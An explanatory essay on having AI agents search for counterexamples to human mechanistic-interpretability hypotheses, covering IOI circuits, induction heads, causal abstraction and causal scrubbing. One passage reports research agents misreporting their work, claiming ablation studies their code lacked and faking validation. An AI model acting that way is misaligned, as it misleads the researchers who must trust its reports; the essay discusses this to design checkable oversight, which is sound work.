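# Using AI agents to search for counterexamples to human hypotheses about how a model works

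## The proposal and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the calculations inside it. A mechanistic hypothesis is a claim about which internal parts of a model compute what, and how they combine to produce a behaviour. For example, a researcher might claim that a few parts of a language model detect the name that occurs twice in a sentence and stop the model from repeating it. Such hypotheses are easy to make plausible but hard to test, and the people who test them are usually the people who proposed them.

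In one proposal, a person states a precise hypothesis about how a model works, and an AI agent (here, a language model that can run code and choose its own next experiment) looks for a counterexample. A counterexample is an input, or a deliberate change to the internals of the model being studied, that makes the model do something the hypothesis rules out. The person checks any counterexample the agent reports and, if it holds up, repairs or drops the hypothesis. A valid counterexample is fairly simple to interpret, but it is much less clear how much support the hypothesis gains when the agent finds none.

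### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers to predict the next token. The activations of an internal part of the network are the numbers it produces on a given input. Most language models are transformers, in which attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head gives weights to the tokens so far and copies information from the ones with high weights. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Interpretability researchers have studied it more than almost any other model.

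A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that someone claims carries out a behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed one for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The circuit has 26 attention heads in 7 classes. At its core, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. The "S-inhibition heads" (S for subject) use that information to turn attention away from "John", and the "name-mover heads" then copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit for faithfulness (it reproduces the model's behaviour), completeness (it leaves out no head that matters) and minimality (it contains no head that doesn't). They found support for all three, but also signs of gaps in the explanation.

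*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task at 79.7%. A handful of prompts is therefore enough to refute the hypothesis "GPT-2 small always answers with the name that occurs once", but a hypothesis about how the model arrives at its correct answers can be consistent with all of its wrong answers. Whether a wrong answer is a counterexample depends on the hypothesis's scope, the set of inputs and interventions on which it is supposed to hold.

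Induction heads are the other running example. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, many language models predict "B", whatever A and B are. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mechanism made up of two heads. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the identity of the token just before it. When the current token is "A", the induction head, in a later layer, finds a token marked with "A" and raises the probability that this token, "B", comes next. The mechanism works even on sequences that were not in the training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) acknowledges that it was at first "a bit vague" about the definition, using the name for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. It is natural to start with a loose definition, but a search for counterexamples needs a more precise one.

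Some hypotheses concern features instead of heads. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that someone claims represents one concept. Researchers often get candidate features from a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They then read the texts that activate an entry and give it a label such as "legal language", which is itself a small mechanistic hypothesis.

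Researchers test any of these claims by intervening, which means changing an activation during a run and seeing what happens to the output. The crudest intervention sets a head's activations to zero, and a gentler one replaces them with their average. Resampling ablation replaces them with activations the same head produced on another input. *Causal Scrubbing*, a method published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses resampling because zeros and averages can push the model into states it never normally enters. Resampled activations are ordinary for the head but carry no information about the present input.

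### Who does what

With these terms, the division of labour runs as follows.

1. A person writes down the mechanistic hypothesis, its scope, and a tolerance, which is the size of deviation they agree in advance to accept.
2. The person, or a program that the person supplies, works out what the hypothesis forbids.
3. The searcher, meaning the AI agent or algorithm that looks for counterexamples, tries to produce a forbidden result. It can write unusual sentences, swap activations between runs, and build on near misses.
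4. The person reruns the reported case and confirms that it lies inside the scope and exceeds the tolerance.
5. The person narrows the hypothesis, adds a missing part or gives it up. A revised version goes back to the searcher.

One claim about the IOI circuit is that its S-inhibition heads signal to the rest of the circuit which name to avoid. To test this, the searcher can run the model on "Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", where "Mary" is the repeated name, save the activations of the S-inhibition heads, and insert them into a run on the original sentence. If the claim is right, the model's answer should change from "Mary" to "John". If the model still prefers "Mary" by a margin above the tolerance, the claim is wrong or incomplete. The searcher looks for a pair of sentences for which this happens.

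A search that finds no valid counterexample gives a null result. The strength of this evidence for the hypothesis depends on the searcher's detection power, which is the probability that it finds a counterexample if the hypothesis is false. People can estimate detection power by testing the searcher on planted errors, which are hypotheses they already know to be false.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest working example of the searcher's role. Earlier researchers had compared activations on reasoning text and on other text, and had called the features with the largest differences "reasoning features". Ma and colleagues treated that label as a hypothesis and tried to refute it. For the features that survived simpler tests, a language model wrote passages without any reasoning that were meant to activate the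 feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that were meant not to. They ran the target model to check whether each attempt had worked. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they found no feature that met their criteria for tracking reasoning. People did less here than in the proposal, because a statistical ranking chose the features and the language model guessed what each one responded to before trying to refute the guess.

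### Reasons for dividing it this way

A counterexample is usually much easier to check than to find. Suppose IOI prompts draw on 100 first names, 20 places, 20 objects and 15 sentence patterns. Choosing two different names and one of everything else gives 100 × 99 × 20 × 20 × 15, or about 59 million prompts, without counting other sentence structures or changes to the activations. Checking one reported prompt takes a single run of a small model. The difference is largest for claims about every input in the scope. A single bad prompt doesn't refute a claim that something holds on average, so a person then needs a sample and a statistical test. Checking an intervention can also take judgement, since a strange enough change to the activations will break any model and may reveal little about how the model normally works.

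The person also doesn't have to trust the agent that found the counterexample, because they can run the prompt themselves and see whether it contradicts the hypothesis. This matters because research agents do misreport their work. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, said that the bottleneck had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they produce. In his examples, one agent claimed ablation studies that its code did not contain, and another agent's "validation" only looked up whether a component was on a list. A null result can't be checked by running one prompt, because it depends on how well the agent searched. An agent that skipped half its experiments could still give a reassuring report that it found nothing.

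Because people write the hypotheses, they also control the wording, scope and tolerance, and at least one person understands each hypothesis. However, the search covers only the hypotheses that people think of. If a model uses concepts that have no human word, nobody will write down the right hypothesis, and the searcher will keep refuting wrong ones.

There is some evidence that AI should propose hypotheses and people should test them, rather than the reverse. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026) reports on language-model agents that were given a circuit and asked to explain its parts. The stronger models' first hypotheses usually had a basis in the evidence, and the main failures came later, when the agents tested and revised them. But those agents were testing their own explanations, whereas the proposal uses a separate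 searcher. If that searcher raises a false alarm, a rerun is enough to catch it. Missed counterexamples are the serious problem, and people can measure how often they occur.

### The case in general: *Sound Agentic Science*

The fullest argument for using agents to refute hypotheses comes from outside interpretability. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, write about agents that analyse data in fields such as biomedicine. They start by contrasting these with agents that write software, which can run their programs and eliminate a wrong version with each failed test. An agent that analyses a fixed dataset cannot run a new experiment on nature. It can only try other statistical choices, so more work tends to produce a larger number of plausible explanations without eliminating the wrong ones.

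They demonstrate this with two agents and one dataset, the US health survey NHANES for 2017–2018. Agent A had instructions to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and Agent B had instructions to find no correlation. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend. Agent A found that each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a standard depression questionnaire (p = 0.0006). Agent B found no evidence of an association, with a change of +0.005 points per 10 nmol/L (p = 0.855).

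Fa and Culjak propose a "falsification-first standard", under which anyone who publishes a claim from agent-assisted analysis should also publish the best attempt to refute that claim. They argue that researchers always knew they should do this but mostly didn't because it was expensive. If an agent can produce an analysis at almost no cost, it can do the same for attempted refutations. Journals could ask for a runnable analysis and let reviewers run their own agents on it. Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, a 2025 system by Kexin Huang and colleagues, as a sign that this is feasible. POPPER's agents design a series of tests that could falsify a hypothesis and combine the results in a way that controls the rate of false positives. Its experiments are still analyses of existing databases, and Fa and Culjak want the same effort to go into designing new experiments.

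Their demonstration is weaker than it looks because the two agents' results don't contradict each other. Agent A's estimate is −0.0045 points per 1 nmol/L, which falls within Agent B's 95% confidence interval of −0.0050 to +0.0060 in the same units. Agent B chose an analysis too imprecise to tell a small effect from none. It was also following instructions to make the association disappear, so it was in effect the critic that a falsification-first standard calls for. An agent told to attack a claim must therefore also produce something that other people can rerun with the same result.

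Tan calls interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents, since the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test most claims by intervening on the model directly. Interpretability is therefore close to the software side of Fa and Culjak's contrast.

### Where the idea comes from, and its opposite

No single author seems to have set out the whole scheme. Redwood Research described an early form of the idea within interpretability in a 2022 post, which expressed a wish for "the interpretability equivalent of property-based testing". In property-based testing, a programmer writes a property that must hold for every input, such as that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. A tool then generates inputs until one breaks the property or time runs out. Redwood Research wanted something similar because researchers were judging explanations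 by ad hoc methods, each of which required deep knowledge of the particular case. Causal scrubbing supplies part of this by deriving tests mechanically from a formal hypothesis and swapping activations that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable. But it reports an average over random swaps, whereas a property-based testing tool would report the one case that fails.

Agents that choose their own experiments came soon after. MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* describes an "automated interpretability agent" that MIT researchers built in 2023. The agent tries words such as "tree", "happiness" and "car" on an artificial neuron, finds that "car" gets the strongest response, and then tries planes and boats to find out whether the neuron responds to cars or to transport in general. A searcher has to run similar tests, but on a human's hypothesis rather than its own.

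Most later systems have kept to that pattern. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, writes three to five hypotheses in each round and picks experiments to distinguish between them. *Mechanist* (2026) goes furthest. A person supplies a topic, and separate agents generate hypotheses, run experiments from a library of 32 interpretability methods, verify the evidence and revise. When the AI proposes and people check, a person has to decide whether to believe a general claim that a machine wrote. Under the proposal, a person only has to decide whether one case breaks a claim that a person wrote.

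*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez's Oxford research agenda of January 2026, also has the AI propose the hypotheses, though it gives people a large role. In Barez's example, a doctor asks a medical AI why it advised against surgery. An agent proposes several possible mechanisms, such as the patient's age lowering the recommendation directly or activating a more general "risk" circuit. The agent then builds cases that separate the two, such as a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few, and discards the hypotheses that don't fit. The doctor reads the surviving explanation in medical terms and says what is wrong with it, and the system permanently edits the model. The agenda describes a plan, and Barez says it is not a finished system.

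The agenda's method of building cases that discriminate between hypotheses would work just as well for hypotheses written by people. Its standard of proof is more doubtful. Barez wants to use the outcome of an intervention as the ground truth for an explanation, so that the explanation counts as having identified the right parts if editing them fixes the error. But an edit can fix an answer for other reasons, such as by damaging a later part of the model that the answer also depends on. The agenda does include plans to scan for side effects after each edit and to test the system on models with planted defects, where the researchers know the true cause.

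## Stating a hypothesis that could turn out false

A searcher can look for a counterexample only after someone has written down what would count as one. It is easier to see what this involves in a model small enough to understand completely.

### A three-digit toy model

The toy model takes three digits from 0 to 9, which gives 1,000 possible inputs, and answers True or False. Part A checks whether the first digit is greater than 3, and part B does the same for the second digit. Part C checks whether all three digits are equal. The output part answers True if A or B is true, but flips its answer if C is true. So the model answers True on (5, 2, 7) and False on (1, 2, 7), where C has no effect. C flips the answer to False on (5, 5, 5) and to True on (2, 2, 2). The flip affects 10 of the 1,000 inputs.

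A researcher who has tried a few dozen inputs, none with three equal digits, might hypothesise that the model answers True exactly when the first or second digit exceeds 3, and that the third digit is irrelevant. Redwood Research used this hypothesis to introduce causal scrubbing, but on a model without the flip. With the flip, both parts of the hypothesis are false. The model answers False on (5, 5, 5), even though the first two digits exceed 3, and changing the third digit to 6 makes it answer True.

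### What the statement has to fix

A testable hypothesis specifies the behaviour, the scope, which parts of the model matter, what each of those parts represents, which parts don't matter, and the tolerance. A researcher who leaves one of these open will end up deciding it after seeing the counterexample, when they have a motive to favour the hypothesis.

The behaviour is the feature of the output that the hypothesis should explain. In the toy model this is the answer. In a language model it could be the most likely next token, the probability of one particular token, or the whole distribution over tokens. Suppose an IOI circuit gives "Mary" a probability of 60% where the full model gives 90%. The circuit still reproduces the behaviour if that is "prefers Mary to John", but it is far off if the behaviour is the probability of "Mary". In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill,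 MacLeod and colleagues (2023) present a method for testing which routes through a network matter. They chose to explain only the probability that their language model gave to the actual next token, so a part that only moves probability around among the other tokens counts as unimportant.

They also treat the dataset as part of the behaviour, because the same part of a network can do different things on different kinds of text. Had the researcher with the toy model written "on typical inputs", the researcher could have replied that (5, 5, 5) isn't typical. The scope also has to include a rule about which activations the searcher may insert during interventions. Otherwise the researcher can dismiss any awkward result as the product of an unnatural state.

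A vague list of parts is also hard to prove wrong. No experiment on a single head can refute "Some early heads detect the repeated name", because the researcher can always point to a different head. Naming the heads solves this problem but doesn't specify what they do. In the toy model, "A and B matter" is true, and it would still be true if A checked whether the first digit was odd. To make a testable claim about what A does, the researcher has to say something like "A is true exactly when the first digit exceeds 3". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues deliberately leave such claims out of their formal hypotheses. Each hypothesis consists of a graph of the model's computation, a measure of how different two outputs are, a set of important parts or paths, and a distribution of inputs. They call this localisation because it concerns where the work happens, not what the work is.

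Researchers often forget to state which parts of a model don't matter. If a hypothesis names only A and B, and changing C turns out to flip the output, someone can still say that nobody claimed C did nothing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this by treating everything outside the important set as unimportant by default, so resampling its activations shouldn't change the output. In their example, identical voters decide a behaviour by majority. Any set containing more than half of the voters passes the test because the rest can't change the result, even though they also vote. Passing therefore shows that the named parts are sufficient, but a different test is needed to show that nothing else contributes.

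That leaves the tolerance. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define the average unexplained effect of a hypothesis H as

AUE(H) = E[ δ( G(x), G_H(x, x′) ) ]

G(x) is the model's output on an input x, and G_H(x, x′) is its output on x after every unimportant part has received its activation from another input x′. δ measures the distance between the two outputs, and E is the average over the pairs of inputs in the scope. In principle the distance should be zero on every pair. They found this too strict for modern networks, because they would have had to shrink the scope severely or call nearly every part important. But an average can be small while the error on a few inputs is very large, so they suggest using the maximum when rare failures matter. For the toy model, the flip would be compatible with an average error of 2% but not with a maximum error of zero. A researcher who writes only "approximately"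 can choose between these standards after seeing the result.

### From "this head does induction" to a claim that can fail

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* partly tightens the loose version by defining induction heads by whether they complete the "A B" pattern on a sequence of random tokens that occurs twice. Because the tokens are random, a head that just copies whatever would plausibly come next can't pass. Real heads complete the pattern to varying degrees, so the definition still needs a cutoff. It also doesn't cover how heads complete the pattern or what they do on ordinary text.

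Redwood's follow-up post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, supplies much of the rest for one small model with two layers of eight attention heads. The researchers used attention patterns to identify heads 1.5 and 1.6 (layer 1, heads 5 and 6, counting from zero) as induction heads and head 0.0 as the head that marks each token with the one before it. They limited the scope to web text passages whose last token was on a fixed list of tokens after which induction tends to help. They didn't check whether induction gave the right answer in each passage, so the scope still includes cases where the model shouldn't copy, which would be tempting to leave out.

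Next they split the claim into three parts, one for each input of an attention head. The head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies the value from the tokens whose keys match. According to the standard account, the query and the value should come straight from the token itself, and the key should come only from head 0.0. Everything else that layer 0 passes to the induction heads shouldn't matter.

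For the measure, they used the model's loss, which is high when the model predicts the next token badly. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the induction heads received activations from unrelated text. Each hypothesis is then scored by the share of this 0.053 gap that it restores. With an illustrative tolerance of 90%, the strict claim reads:

> On web text ending in a listed token, heads 1.5 and 1.6 of this model find the token to copy by matching the current token against keys that carry only the identity of the previous token, which head 0.0 supplies. They then copy that token directly. Replacing every other input to the two heads with activations from another text preserves at least 90% of their contribution to the loss.

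The simple account fails badly. The claim about values restored 90% of the gap, the claim about keys 79%, and the claim about queries 51%, but all of them together restored only 35%. Redwood had asked some of the researchers who wrote *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* to guess the numbers, and their guesses were roughly right. So people who knew the subject well already expected the simple account to miss most of the effect. The loose claim was compatible with that result, so people could keep repeating it.

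Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested almost the same claim on what appears to be the same model and got 28.2% for all its parts together. The claim about values, which scored 90% in Redwood's post, scored 64.1%. They included every token of ordinary web text instead of a list of favourable ones. They also measured the absolute change in loss on each token, so that improvements on some tokens couldn't cancel out damage on others. A researcher who required 85% would have accepted the claim about values under Redwood's test and rejected it under Goldowsky-Dill's.

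### Claims about a feature, a circuit and an algorithm

A feature's label may name the wrong concept. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model that refuses a request has picked up on toxicity itself or on something that often goes with it, such as the mention of a demographic group. Suppose a researcher labels a feature "toxicity". If a friendly sentence about a demographic group strongly activates the feature, that sentence is a counterexample, and so is a toxic sentence that doesn't activate it.

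If the researcher also claims that the feature causes refusals, the searcher can intervene on it. The standard measure is the indirect effect, which Mueller and colleagues write as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m is some measure of the output, such as the probability of a refusal, and x is the input. The feature's activation z is z₁ in a normal run, and do(z = z₂) means that the experimenter sets it to z₂. If the difference in m between the two runs is close to zero on toxic requests, that counts against the causal claim, but the label might still be right, since a model can represent something without using it. Mueller and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as a correlational method for this reason, and a label that comes from one isn't yet a claim about what the feature does.

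For a circuit, the usual counterexample is an input on which the circuit alone, with everything else resampled, behaves differently from the full model. If the model makes a mistake and the circuit makes the same one, that input is not a counterexample. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits diverged most from their models, and found that two of them, including the IOI circuit, failed on harmless inputs from the task they were supposed to explain. If a researcher also claims that the circuit is minimal, a part of it that makes no difference is a counterexample too.

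A hypothesis about a model's whole algorithm includes claims about the intermediate steps. Suppose two networks add three numbers perfectly, but one adds the first two numbers and then the third, while the other starts with the last two. Both give the same answer on every input, so if a researcher has the order of the steps wrong, the searcher can only find out by intervening on the intermediate results.

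### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal language for stating hypotheses about how a model works. The Stanford AI Lab explains it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a subtotal, S1, keeps the third number separate, and then adds it to S1. This hypothesis is a small causal model, meaning a set of variables with a rule for computing each one.

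On the input [1, 3, 5], S1 is 4 and the answer is 9. On [4, 5, 6], S1 is 9 and the answer is 15. If S1 in the first run is replaced with the 9 from the second, the causal model answers 9 + 5 = 14. To test the researcher's hypothesis that a hidden unit, L3, holds the subtotal, the searcher makes the same swap in the network by running both inputs and inserting L3's activation from the [4, 5, 6] run into the [1, 3, 5] run. An answer of 14 supports the hypothesis. If the network still answers 9, the swap made no difference in this case. If it answers 15, L3 may be carrying the whole sum.

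This operation is an interchange intervention. The input being run is the base, and the input that supplies the replacement is the source. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, build the general definition on it. It starts with a low-level model L, which is the network, and a high-level model H, which is the human's algorithm. An alignment gives each variable of H its own group of activations in L, with no overlaps, and a rule for translating the activations in the group into a value of the variable. Activations that belong to no variable go into a leftover group. H is then an abstraction of L under this alignment if, for every intervention i that the alignment can translate,

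τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

where ω turns an intervention on the network into the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the state of the whole network. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. If this fails for one intervention, H isn't an exact abstraction of L.

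Geiger and colleagues use a task with four shapes in two pairs, where the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair separately, then compares the two results. For the base input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), the answer is False because only the first pair matches. For the source input (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), it is also False because only the second pair matches. Copying the activations of the neurons for the second pair from the source run into the base run should make both pairs register as matching and change the answer to True. This is a demanding test because neither run gave that answer on its own.

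For this example they built a network by hand to implement the algorithm. With three shapes there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so there are 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose an input and two source inputs, one for each intermediate result being replaced. They used code to confirm that the network and the algorithm agree on all of them. For a network trained on the task, they could not tell from the weights whether it used the algorithm. In earlier work, Geiger and colleagues had found a rotation of the hidden layer's activations that made the algorithm fit. When a researcher fits the alignment to data in this way, some of the agreement is due to the fitting. The researcher should therefore finalize the alignment before the search starts, and the searcher should use inputs that were not used to find it.

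In this language, the researcher's hypothesis about the toy model has one variable for "the first digit exceeds 3", aligned with A, another for "the second digit exceeds 3", aligned with B, and an output that is true if either variable is true. Part C goes into the leftover group. When the base is (5, 2, 7) and A's activation is replaced with the one from the source (1, 6, 0), both variables are false. The hypothesis predicts False, and the model answers False. When the base is (5, 5, 5) and the source is the same, the hypothesis predicts True because B's variable is still true, but the model answers False because C flips the output.

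The definition covers only interventions on aligned groups, so it includes no swaps of C. The researcher's claim that C is irrelevant therefore needs its own tests. For example, inserting C's activation from (5, 5, 5) into the run on (5, 2, 7) changes the answer from True to False.

Exact agreement is rare in trained networks, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate versions. The simplest is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, this is ordinary accuracy, and a network can have perfect ordinary accuracy while failing many interchange interventions. For swaps of A in the toy model, the hypothesis fails on the 10,000 pairs whose base has three equal digits, out of 1,000 × 1,000 pairs of base and source, so it scores 99%. In the general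 version, the researcher chooses a measure of similarity, a probability distribution over interventions, a statistic such as the average, and a cutoff. The distribution sets the scope of the hypothesis, and the other choices set the tolerance.

### How much to claim

A researcher can make almost any hypothesis true by narrowing its scope or allowing more errors. The toy model answers True on 838 of its inputs, so even "the model always answers True" counts as correct if the researcher allows enough errors.

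| Hypothesis about the toy model | True? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| True exactly when the first or second digit exceeds 3, on all 1,000 inputs | No, 10 inputs refute it | The flip |
| The same rule, wrong on at most 2% of inputs | Yes | Which inputs it gets wrong, and why |
| The same rule, on the 990 inputs whose digits aren't all equal | Yes | What happens on the other 10 |
| Always True, wrong on at most 20% of inputs | Yes, it is wrong on 162 | The whole mechanism |

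The hypothesis in the top row is the only false one, and it is the most useful to give to a searcher because refuting it reveals the flip. The hypothesis restricted to 990 inputs describes the model well, but hardly anyone would think of that restriction without already knowing about the flip.

Vague claims about parts have the same effect as a wide tolerance. Under Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' measure, the hypothesis that every path through the network is important explains 100% of the behaviour by definition. Redwood ran into a milder form of this problem with induction heads. One revised hypothesis restored 91% of the loss gap, but only because it let several layer-0 heads pass their full output to the induction heads, without specifying what those heads were doing. The researchers were unhappy with how little it specified, so they replaced it with a version in which three of those heads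 behave as if they only looked at copies of the current token. This version restored 86%, but it is the better hypothesis because it could have failed in more ways. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many swaps the hypothesis allowed.

The percentage of loss recovered also depends on which loss counts as 0%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that if a network is usually right and confident, scrambling its input makes the loss very large, so even a poor hypothesis appears to recover nearly all of the increase. They suggest a fairer baseline, such as the loss from guessing every option with equal probability.

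How much error to allow depends on what the hypothesis is for. Geiger and colleagues note that safety may call for a perfectly faithful explanation on some inputs and not on others. A tolerance on the average error doesn't suit a searcher very well, because the searcher picks inputs that look troublesome, and these aren't a fair sample of the scope. The researcher can instead set two tolerances, one for the average error over a stated distribution and one for the largest error on any input in a stated set. A random sample tests the average, and the searcher looks for a single input that exceeds the maximum. The set needs a rule that a program can check, like Redwood's list of tokens, to prevent disputes over whether the searcher's input was allowed.

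## Causal scrubbing: swapping activations that should be interchangeable

A researcher who picks by hand which experiments to run on a hypothesis can unintentionally pick experiments that won't contradict it. Causal scrubbing removes this choice. If a hypothesis implies that two activations represent the same thing, swapping them shouldn't change the model's behaviour. The method makes only swaps of this kind, as many as it can at once, and measures how much worse the model performs. By contrast, a researcher using an interchange intervention changes an intermediate result and predicts a new answer.

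### Two graphs and a correspondence

Redwood Research begins with a dataset D and a function f that gives a number for each input, such as the model's loss, or 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The behaviour to explain is the average of f over the dataset, E[f(x)]. A hypothesis about it has three parts:

h = (G, I, c)

G is the network's graph, in which each node is a calculation and the arrows show which calculations feed into which. I is the interpretation's graph, a smaller diagram of how the researcher thinks the network works. The correspondence c pairs every node of I with a different node of G. If an arrow joins two nodes of I, an arrow must also join their partners in G. Under the hypothesis, any node of G without a partner is unimportant.

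In the toy model, G contains the three digits, the parts A, B and C, and the output part. For the researcher's hypothesis, I has a node for "the first digit exceeds 3", which c pairs with A, and a node for "the second digit exceeds 3", which c pairs with B. A third node, "at least one of these is true", is paired with the output part. C and the third digit are not paired with any node in I.

Causal scrubbing lets a researcher test claims about what information a model's components process, as well as which components matter. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an early draft describing the method, that ordinary ablations suit claims about which components matter but generally not claims about what information they process.

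In causal scrubbing, unlike in causal abstraction, the correspondence doesn't include a rule for translating activations into values. The method checks only whether the network treats inputs alike when the interpretation does. If the researcher had described A as checking whether the first digit is at most 3, the method would permit the same swaps, because this description sorts the inputs into the same two groups.

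A researcher can test claims about part of an activation by redrawing G, as long as it still computes the same outputs. Suppose they can predict a head's output a with an estimate b. Since a = b + (a − b), they can draw the estimate and the remainder as separate nodes and leave the remainder without a partner in the hypothesis. If the estimate misses something the model needs, replacing the remainder will hurt performance. They can separate a feature's direction from the rest of an activation in the same way.

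### The permitted swaps and the algorithm

The hypothesis permits two kinds of replacement. In a matched swap, an important part gets its activation from another input on which its partner in I has the same value. The first digit exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other. In a free swap, an unimportant part, such as C, gets its activation from any of the 1,000 inputs in the dataset. Free swaps also apply to anything unimportant that feeds into an important part. A should depend only on the first digit, so the other two digits that reach A can come from any input in the dataset.

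The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node it draws a replacement at random from all those the hypothesis permits. One run on the toy model could go like this:

1. Draw a reference input, say (1, 6, 0). The correct answer is True because the second digit exceeds 3.
2. For the output part, draw an input that also has a first or second digit above 3, say (8, 2, 4).
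3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 2, 4) on whether the first digit exceeds 3, say (5, 9, 1).
4. For B, draw an input that agrees with (8, 2, 4) on whether the second digit exceeds 3, say (7, 0, 7).
5. For C, draw any input, say (3, 6, 2).
6. Run the output part on these activations. A is true, B is false and C is false, so the model answers True, which is correct for (1, 6, 0).

The model never processes (1, 6, 0) itself. In a deeper network, the algorithm would repeat the process for the parts that feed A and B, and so on down to the input. Repeating the whole run thousands of times gives an average, the scrubbed expectation E_scrubbed(h, D). If the hypothesis is right, then

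E_scrubbed(h, D) ≈ E[f(x)]

One way to picture causal scrubbing is as a network in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. The method can be slow because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

When several unimportant parts feed the same node, causal scrubbing takes all their activations from the same random input. This is a judgement call, made so that the result does not depend on whether the researcher drew an attention layer as one node or as eight separate heads. Unimportant parts that feed different nodes get different random inputs, so a scrubbed run can combine activations that no single text would produce together.

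### Why not use zeros or averages

When researchers say that a part doesn't matter, they usually mean that its activations carry no information about the current input that the behaviour needs. Resampling tests this claim. They rarely mean that the model never reads the activations, since replacing them with huge numbers would break almost any model.

Setting activations to zero or to their average tests a different claim, because it replaces the network with a slightly different one. Suppose a head outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest. Its average output is 0, which the later layers have never received from it, so we don't know how they will respond.

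Ablating an irrelevant part of a model can worsen or improve the model's performance. Suppose a model estimates quantities, and setting an irrelevant part to its average raises the estimates. This ablation makes the part look useful on data where the model's estimates are already too high, but improves the estimates on data where they are too low.

Setting a part's activation to zero can also hide that the part matters. Some networks train with dropout, which randomly sets parts to zero. Such a network might normally rely on parts M1 and M2 but learn to use M3 whenever M2 is zero. A researcher who sets M2 to zero would then see almost no loss of performance and conclude that M2 does nothing. If the researcher instead replaces M2's activation with one from another input, M2 stays on but supplies the wrong information, and performance falls.

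### Loss recovered

A scrubbed model nearly always does somewhat worse than the original, so the researchers needed a scale. They put the original model's loss, L_model, at 100%. For 0% they used L_shuffled, the loss when they randomly reassigned the correct answers among the inputs. If L_scrubbed is the loss after scrubbing, then

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

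The result isn't a true fraction, since it can be negative or exceed 100%. The 0% mark is also very low, for the reason Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave about scrambled inputs.

### Results on balanced brackets

The first test was a small transformer, with three layers of two heads, that decides whether a string of up to 40 round brackets is balanced. For example, "(())" is balanced and "())(" is not. From earlier work, the researchers believed they knew its algorithm. Claim 1 was that three heads pass the important information to the output. They thought heads 1.0 and 2.0 (numbered by layer and head) check that the string has as many opening as closing brackets and starts with an opening one, while head 2.1 checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Claim 2 described how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information, mainly from head 0.0, which computes the proportion of opening brackets.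 Claim 3 described how head 2.1 checks the string position by position.

Redwood Research reported the percentages recovered for each set of claims. The last row of the table is for comparison. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignores its input and always gives a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57.

| What produces the answers | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
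|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| Scrubbed under claim 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Scrubbed under claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Scrubbed under claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Scrubbed under all three claims | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Always a 26% chance of "balanced" | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |

The score falls as the claims become more specific, because more specific claims permit more swaps. Under all three claims, one run combined activations from up to 51 different inputs. The researchers concluded that their account was reasonable but subtly wrong in several ways.

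A constant guess that ignores the input would recover 87%, which is more than the full hypothesis did. One of the researchers later acknowledged this in a comment and said that the original post should have included the comparison. They still considered the result meaningful, because the model is so confident that each wrong answer adds a lot to the loss, and simply rescaling the scrubbed model's outputs would probably beat the constant guess. The scrubbed model was right on 82% of the strings, compared with 74% for a constant guess, which supports this view. Even so, a score in the eighties on this scale is weak evidence for a hypothesis.

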